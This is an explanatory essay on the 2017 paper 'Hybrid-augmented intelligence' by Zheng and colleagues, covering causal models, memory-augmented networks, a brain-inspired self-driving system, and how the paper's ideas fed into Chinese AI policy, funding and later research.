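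### Causal models

A causal model represents what causes what. Zheng and colleagues distinguish physical causality, as when one ball knocks another, from social causality, as when someone crosses a room because they want a drink. They cite research on infants, including studies of whose gaze infants follow and how they respond to objects that seem to pursue goals. The idea is that a machine with expectations like an infant's could understand a scene from few examples.

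The paper also takes two simple structures from psychology. In one, the common-cause schema, a single cause has several effects, as flu causes both fever and cough. Fever and cough tend to occur together, but a drug that only lowers the fever will not stop the cough. A machine that had learned only that the two symptoms occur together could easily recommend the wrong treatment.

In a common-effect schema, several causes can produce the same effect. Suppose rain and a sprinkler each wet a lawn on 20% of days, independently of each other, and nothing else wets it. The lawn is wet on 36% of days, so when it is wet, the probability of rain is 0.20/0.36, or about 56%. Learning that the sprinkler was on lowers the probability of rain back to 20%. Psychologists call this "explaining away", because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet lawn.

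These structures are precise, but the paper does not explain how a machine would discover them. The same correlations often fit several structures. If patients who take a drug die more often than others, the drug may be harmful, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. A hospital would need a trial, or good knowledge of how its doctors decide who gets the drug, to tell the difference.

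Recent experiments have tested whether language models can use a causal structure once they have one. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) gave four models common-effect problems that psychologists had earlier given to undergraduates. GPT-4o and Claude 3 showed at least some explaining away, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro showed none. People tended to assume mistakenly that if one cause was present, the other probably was too, even when the two were independent.

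*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports a clearer difference between models and people. Most of the models tested explained away strongly and treated independent causes as independent, whereas people explained away weakly and often treated such causes as related. Abstract wording or irrelevant text changed many models' answers, though asking them to reason step by step often helped. Larger and newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly changed their answers.

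A machine that reasoned more like a person would do worse on these problems. The models also learned from text, without built-in causal schemas. But both studies used only the common-effect structure and stated in advance what could cause what, so they don't show how well a model would find causes in hospital records or video.

### Memory and the evolution of knowledge

For memory, "Hybrid-augmented intelligence" could draw on working systems. In 2014 Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the neural Turing machine, a neural network with a separate memory that it can read and change. An ordinary network stores what it has learned in its connections, where engineers cannot easily add or replace a single fact.

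The memory consists of numbered slots. To read from it, the network produces a pattern, compares it with the contents of every slot, and gives each slot a weight according to the match. The weights add up to one, and the result is the weighted average of the slots:

r = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Suppose two slots hold 10 and 50, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The network reads 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14. To write, it can move each slot towards a new value by a fraction equal to its weight, so writing 100 with the same weights changes the slots to 91 and 55. Blending the slots this way makes training possible because a small change in a weight causes a small change in the result. Gradient descent can then gradually adjust where the network reads and what it stores.

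The differentiable neural computer, which Graves and colleagues published in 2016, also kept track of which slots were free and the order in which it had filled them. After training on random networks of points, it could plan routes on a map of the London Underground. Zheng and colleagues cite both systems and propose a network that uses memory and reasoning to understand visual scenes. This proposal was the most concrete part of their programme because other researchers had already built its main component.

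In June 2017, four months after the paper appeared, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It kept the weighted reading but replaced the separate memory with, in effect, the text itself. For each word or part of a word, a transformer compares a pattern with patterns for the preceding text, turns the matches into weights, and takes a weighted average. Because a transformer can process a whole training passage at once, rather than one step at a time like earlier networks, developers could train much larger models on much more text.

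The main drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 words needs about a million comparisons, and one of 100,000 words needs about ten billion. Partly for this reason, separate memory has returned in simpler forms. Developers connect models to searchable document collections and let agents keep notes in files, and some researchers are again building trainable memories into the network.

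"Knowledge evolution" means that a machine keeps revising what it knows and uses old knowledge to learn new things faster, but the paper offers no equation or procedure for it as precise as the neural Turing machine's. Large transformers do part of this. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. A model loses what it learns this way when the conversation ends, unless the system saves it somewhere.

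Making new knowledge permanent is harder, because training a network on new material can damage what it learned before. The paper cites a 2003 article by Kenneth Norman and Randall O'Reilly, which describes how the brain may avoid this problem by quickly recording single events in the hippocampus and slowly learning general patterns in the cortex. Language models have a roughly similar division between their notes and their trained connections, though engineers arrived at it mainly for practical reasons.

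### From camera images to steering

The authors' plan for driving brings several of these parts together. A network turns camera images into a cognitive map, an internal model of the road and the car's place on it, and then turns the map into control commands. Three of the paper's authors and two colleagues built a version almost at once. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Inspired Cognitive Model with Attention for Self-Driving Cars*, describe how it works:

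1. Three cameras film the car's own lane and the lanes on either side.
2. For each camera, an image network outputs five numbers: four locate the lane's edges and one locates an obstacle.
3. Geometry converts these numbers into distances and the car's angle to the lane.
4. Written rules combine the distances with navigation instructions. If a car blocks the lane ahead, for example, the system moves left if that lane is clear, otherwise right if that one is clear, and otherwise brakes.
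5. A second network, with a memory of the last 20 time steps, calculates the steering angle. Traffic rules set the speed.

A network that goes straight from images to steering may follow the road well, but nobody can tell it to take the next exit. The cognitive map provides a way to give such instructions, and engineers can inspect it when something goes wrong.

The comparison with the brain is looser. Chen and colleagues liken the image network to the visual cortex and the steering network to the motor cortex, but both networks were standard designs. The lane-changing decisions come from a short list of rules. The group also links the system to human-computer collaboration because it learns from recorded human driving. This broadens "hybrid" further, since almost any system that learns from people would qualify.

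On a flat road, the distance to an obstacle is *fH*/*d*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *H* is its height and *d* is how many pixels the obstacle's base lies below the horizon. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, an obstacle 50 pixels below the horizon is 30 metres away, and one 10 pixels below is 150 metres away. A two-pixel error in *d* changes the nearer estimate by a little over a metre, but the farther one by at least 25 metres.

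Chen and colleagues tested perception on real road images. In rain and snow, 87.1% of the lane boundaries the system detected were correct, compared with 47.3% for an earlier method. At night the earlier method was better, with 99.4% correct compared with 90.7%. They tested planning and steering only in a simulator, typically at 40 kilometres an hour, with obstacles 50 to 200 metres ahead. The simulated car changed lanes smoothly, but this is weak evidence of how the system would perform in traffic, where other drivers react.

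To prepare a car for rare situations, Zheng and colleagues propose using generative adversarial networks. One network generates images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The generated road scenes would supplement the real training data. But such a generator learns to imitate its examples. If one real image in 100,000 shows a child running into the road, a perfect imitator would produce such images just as rarely. Engineers therefore need to be able to request particular scenes, which they can do with a conditional adversarial network, a variant the paper cites. A picture also does not show what would happen next if the car braked or swerved.

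By 2026 developers had better tools for both purposes. In February that year Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates scenes a user can move through. Engineers can request a tornado or an elephant on the road, and the simulator produces matching camera and laser-sensor data. The aim is the same as in the 2017 paper, though other kinds of generative model have largely replaced adversarial networks.

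Companies differ on how much of the cognitive map to keep. Tesla relies on cameras and on networks that learn most of the steps from image to control. Waymo adds laser sensors and radar, and its system represents objects and lanes explicitly alongside learned features. In 2025, Waymo's researchers compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles on public roads without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

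Even a Waymo car can request advice from a remote worker when it encounters an unclear situation, such as an unusual road closure, though it continues to control its own steering and brakes. As in the human-in-the-loop form, the system refers a doubtful case to a person.

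## How Chinese policy and research took up the paper

The paper's main topics appeared in national policy five months after its publication. On 8 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Hybrid-augmented intelligence is the third of the plan's eight areas of basic theory, and most of the seven phrases in the entry on it have a match in the paper.

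| Phrase in the plan | Closest match in the paper |
|---|---|
| "Human-in-the-loop" hybrid-augmented intelligence | The human-in-the-loop form |
| Behaviour enhancement through human-machine symbiosis, and brain-computer collaboration | No close match |
| Machine intuitive reasoning and causal models | Two components of the cognitive-computing form |
| Associative memory models and knowledge evolution | Its third component, the evolution of memory and knowledge |
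| Learning methods for complex data and tasks | Research questions about learning across tasks and from human knowledge |
| Collaborative computing for cloud robots | Cloud robotics, one of the seven applications |
| Understanding real-world situations, and coordinating groups of people and machines | Visual scene understanding and, more loosely, joint decisions in companies |

The plan's main text also lists intuitive reasoning, causal models, memory and knowledge evolution in the same order as the paper's abstract. Intuitive reasoning was an unusual goal for AI research in 2017, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

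The plan also shares applications with the paper. Under hybrid-augmented intelligence, it proposes platforms for online education, shared driving, and the analysis of industrial complexity and risk, all among the paper's seven fields. It adds a system to support the safe running of nuclear power stations.

The plan's list of technologies also includes a hybrid-augmented framework for "parallel management and control", an approach that Wang Fei-Yue, the last of the paper's nine authors, had promoted since the 2000s. In this approach, engineers run a computer model of a system, such as a factory or a city's traffic, alongside the real one, test decisions on the model, and use the results to steer the real system.

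All this shows that the two texts are related, but not that the plan's drafters worked from the paper. The plan does not name its drafters. It also gives priority to all five technologies in Pan's AI 2.0 article, so the Academy of Engineering's work on AI 2.0 is probably a source for both texts. The phrase about enhancing behaviour fits Pan's exoskeletons and wearable devices better than Zheng's referral procedure. The plan could even have influenced the paper, since governments take months to prepare such plans and the authors may have known about it in advance.

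The plan differs from the paper in aiming for hybrid-augmented intelligence that learns and thinks at roughly the human level or above. It does not specify whether the system that reaches this level includes a person. If it does, the aim is fairly modest, because the person already thinks at the human level and the machine only has to help. Reaching that level with a machine alone would be one of the most ambitious aims in the plan, and success would remove much of the paper's case for keeping people involved.

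The plan also gives "hybrid" new meanings. It applies the word to computer architectures that combine different kinds of hardware, and its platforms for hybrid-augmented intelligence include supercomputing centres, which are just as useful for other kinds of AI. Brain-like perception, learning and memory have a separate entry among the plan's eight areas of theory, so the paper's cognitive-computing form is divided between two headings.

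### From the plan to funding

The plan created a national AI megaproject to fund research on its priorities. *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, the draft of the megaproject's first 2020 call for proposals, names hybrid-augmented intelligence as one of five main directions. Only one of its 22 topics, on online education, has the term in its title. Researchers working on that topic had to test their system in more than ten subjects at more than 20 schools, with about ten thousand students.

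Other topics cover the paper's ideas without the "hybrid" label. One combines intuitive reasoning and causal analysis with common-sense learning, and applicants could demonstrate the results in autonomous, crowd or hybrid-augmented systems. This treats intuition and causal models as useful for AI in general, which is probably more accurate than classing them as "hybrid".

Another topic, shared driving, required applicants to study how conflicts between driver and machine arise and to measure how quickly the system reassigns control in an emergency. This work addresses the problem that doubtful cases on the road cannot wait to be referred to a person. The targets also include a score of at least eight out of ten from drivers for predictability and satisfaction. A driver who knows what the car will do is better prepared to take over, but drivers can also be satisfied with an unsafe system.

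The topic closest to the referral procedure concerns cancer. Researchers were to model the uncertainty in a system's conclusions and use it to improve how doctors and the system divided the work. They had to test the system on at least 3,000 cases in five leading hospitals, and the rate at which doctors accepted its output had to exceed 90%.

That last target could reward the wrong behaviour. Doctors who approved everything without reading it would produce an acceptance rate of 100%. If the machine were right in 85% of cases and the doctors corrected every error, together they would make no mistakes, but the project would miss its target because the doctors accepted only 85% of the output. A better test would compare the doctors and the machine together with each of them alone. The targets for driving, education and cancer do not require this comparison.

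By 2025 national policy had shifted its emphasis from research to adoption. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target of more than 70% for the use of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Its provisions on applications, models, data and computing power refer to "human-computer coordination" in workplaces, teaching and social science, and to "human-computer symbiosis" in how officials govern, but do not mention hybrid-augmented intelligence.

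The 2017 plan had already used these looser phrases, predicting that collaboration between people and machines would become the main way of producing goods and services, but the technical programme attached to them later disappeared. A policy for spreading AI through the economy needs such a programme less, so its absence doesn't show that the state has stopped funding the research. The term also still appears in the name of a national key laboratory for human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence. Zheng was its director in July 2026, according to the Chinese news site The Paper.

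### How researchers have used the paper

The index OpenAlex listed 366 citations of the paper in May 2026. An April 2026 copy of Xi'an Jiaotong University's page for Zheng and colleagues shows 373, from the commercial index Scopus. That is about 40 a year, more than most papers receive, but it includes every passing mention in an introduction. The ways researchers have used the two-part definition are more informative.

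Some Chinese researchers have adopted the paper's division in full. The later chapter *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* keeps both forms and calls the combination an "ultimate" trustworthy approach to developing AI. That claim goes beyond the evidence. Having a person check doubtful cases can make a system more trustworthy, at least if the confidence scores are good, but resembling a brain does not make a machine trustworthy. Other Chinese researchers keep the division but use the name "human-machine augmented intelligence". They include brain-computer interfaces in the human-in-the-loop form, which brings it closer to the phrase in the plan that had no match in the paper.

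Others develop only the first form. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, an article in a Chinese electronics journal, assigns data processing and logical reasoning to machines, and unstructured problems and difficult ethical choices to people. A human-in-the-loop mechanism lets the system adjust as it runs. The article also proposes a traceable record of each decision to show who is accountable for what. This would be useful in Zheng's procedure, where a label might come from the model or the doctor. Engineers used the phrase "human in the loop" long before 2017, so work of this kind is weak evidence of the influence of Zheng's paper.

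The most useful criticism came in 2021, when Wei Xu, a specialist in human factors, and his coauthors asked who is in charge when people and AI systems work together. They proposed "human-controlled" hybrid intelligence, in which people keep the final authority. The human-in-the-loop form does not guarantee this, because the machine's confidence score determines which cases the doctor sees.

A hospital could give doctors more control by letting them set the cut-off and open any scan they choose. This might make the results worse, just as experts in public security can do harm by overruling a more accurate machine. Xu's proposal is therefore as much about doctors' authority as about accuracy, and a hospital may have to trade some of one for the other.

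### Whether "hybrid" means a merger

Hannas and Chang, two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offer a much more dramatic interpretation. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021) describes a state programme to bring about a "merger" of human and artificial intelligence. "Merger" is their translation of 混合, the first word of the Chinese term for hybrid-augmented intelligence. They see the plan's entry on hybrid-augmented intelligence as part of a wider Chinese effort that includes brain-inspired AI, the mapping of brain connections, and brain-computer interfaces. They think this work might lead to artificial general intelligence.

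"Hybrid" is the more natural translation of 混合, given how the plan uses the word. The plan applies it to hybrid computing architectures and to models that combine ordinary high-performance computing with quantum algorithms. In both, the parts work together but stay separate, like the engine and electric motor in a hybrid car. For closer integration, such as that of military and civilian research, the plan normally uses 融合, which means "fusion".

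Hannas and Chang also note that the plan uses the word "brain" 27 times and "brain-inspired" about 20 times. The 27 include the 20, because the Chinese word for "brain-inspired" contains the character for "brain". Of the other seven uses, three refer to brain science, and one each to brain-inspired cognitive models, quantum patterns in brain cognition, a "driving brain" for cars, and brain-computer collaboration. Only the last is about linking a person's brain to a machine. The count is good evidence that the state wanted to learn from the brain, but it does little to show that the state wanted to merge people with computers.

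The paper gives the merger reading even less support. In the human-in-the-loop form, a doctor who labels a scan remains separate from the machine, and the cognitive-computing form needs no person at all. Hannas and Chang do not cite the paper, so they may not have had this distinction in mind when they combined the two kinds of research.

Some of the evidence fits their reading. The plan's entry includes brain-computer collaboration, and its main text describes people and machines working together in an integrated way. Hannas and Chang quote Ming Dong, a neural engineer at Tianjin University, who expects AI to become "a part of human beings" through direct connections. That would be a full merger, but it is one scientist's forecast, and he was discussing brain-computer interfaces rather than hybrid-augmented intelligence as a whole.

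The link with general AI is more plausible. In a survey by the two analysts, 74% of Chinese AI scientists thought that brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI, as did 83% of specialists in brain-inspired work. Specialists may be too hopeful about their own field, but the figures show that the ambition was common. The plan also aimed to reach or exceed human intelligence, so the ambition is worth taking seriously. But neither the survey nor the plan shows that the method would work, and the systems that have since come closest to general AI are large language models, which do not copy the brain in any detail.

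In January 2025 Hannas, Chang and two colleagues published a report on Chinese criticism of large language models. They argued that American and European companies had concentrated on these models, while China also supported other routes to general AI, including brain-inspired ones. This argument is easier to defend than the merger reading because it requires only that the Chinese state support several approaches. It also fits the "AI+" policy, which supports research on several technical paths and new model architectures. The cognitive-computing form of hybrid-augmented intelligence in Zheng's paper would be one of those approaches.

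### Zheng's position in 2026

Zheng has since become one of the Chinese scientists who criticise large language models in this way. In August 2026 People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, published an article by Zheng on embodied intelligence, which a reporter had compiled from an interview. Embodied intelligence is AI that senses its surroundings, acts on them and learns from the results. It need not have a human shape, and Zheng counts self-driving cars among the forms closest to large-scale use.

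He argues that today's large models learn mainly from statistical correlation and have a limited grasp of cause and effect, so they can make judgments that sound reasonable but are physically impossible. He considers this one source of hallucinations, or fluent falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI instead attribute confident errors largely to tests that reward guessing. Both explanations may be right, for different errors. A limited grasp of cause and effect probably explains a plan to stack a heavy box on an empty eggshell, but it doesn't explain an invented date of birth.

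Zheng's remedy is to let machines act. An invented factory example shows why this could help. Suppose a machine overheats in 20 of every 100 hours. The heat turns on a fan and also makes the machine more likely to jam, so it jams in 10 of the 20 hot hours but only 4 of the 80 cool ones. A system that only observes will record jams in 50% of the hours when the fan is on and 5% of the hours when it is off, and might infer that the fan causes jams. If the system instead switches the fan on and off at random, and the fan has no effect on the machine, it will record jams in about 14% of hours whether the fan is on or off.

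A language model can learn about cause and effect without acting, by reading about experiments that people have done. Learning by acting is also sometimes too dangerous, as it would be for a car learning what causes crashes. Developers therefore train many robots in simulators, but there the robots can learn only the causes and effects that the simulator's makers built in. Zheng acknowledges that the difference between simulation and reality remains a problem.

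Much of this continues the 2017 paper. Causal models are still central, and the cognitive map, which represented a car's surroundings, has grown into a "world model" that a machine uses to predict the results of its actions before choosing one. The main new idea is that the body plays a part in learning. Zheng still compares machines with infants, but he now emphasises how infants learn by touching, grasping and falling over, rather than what they expect of objects and people, as he did in 2017.

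Zheng's stated goal has also changed. The paper's abstract begins with the long-term aim of making machines "learn and think like human beings". In 2026 he wrote that the essence of embodied intelligence is not to make machines resemble people, and that the test is whether they solve real problems. He hasn't entirely given up the older aim, since he also hopes for systems whose overall cognitive structure is closer to a human's. But usefulness is a better test than resemblance, as AlphaGo Zero's success had already suggested.

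The human-in-the-loop form has become much less prominent. The People's Daily article describes AI that assists doctors in surgery and rehabilitation, but also robots that take over dangerous inspections of bridges and pipelines. The four abilities that Zheng considers necessary do not include referring a case to a person. In a July 2026 lecture reported by the news outlet The Paper, he described "intent-driven" intelligence as a path from today's specialised AI to general AI. His example was a factory system that receives the technical targets for a product, supervises production and helps human engineers manage it. People would presumably still choose the targets, so they would contribute mainly at the start, whereas in the 2017 procedure a person steps in when the machine's confidence is low.
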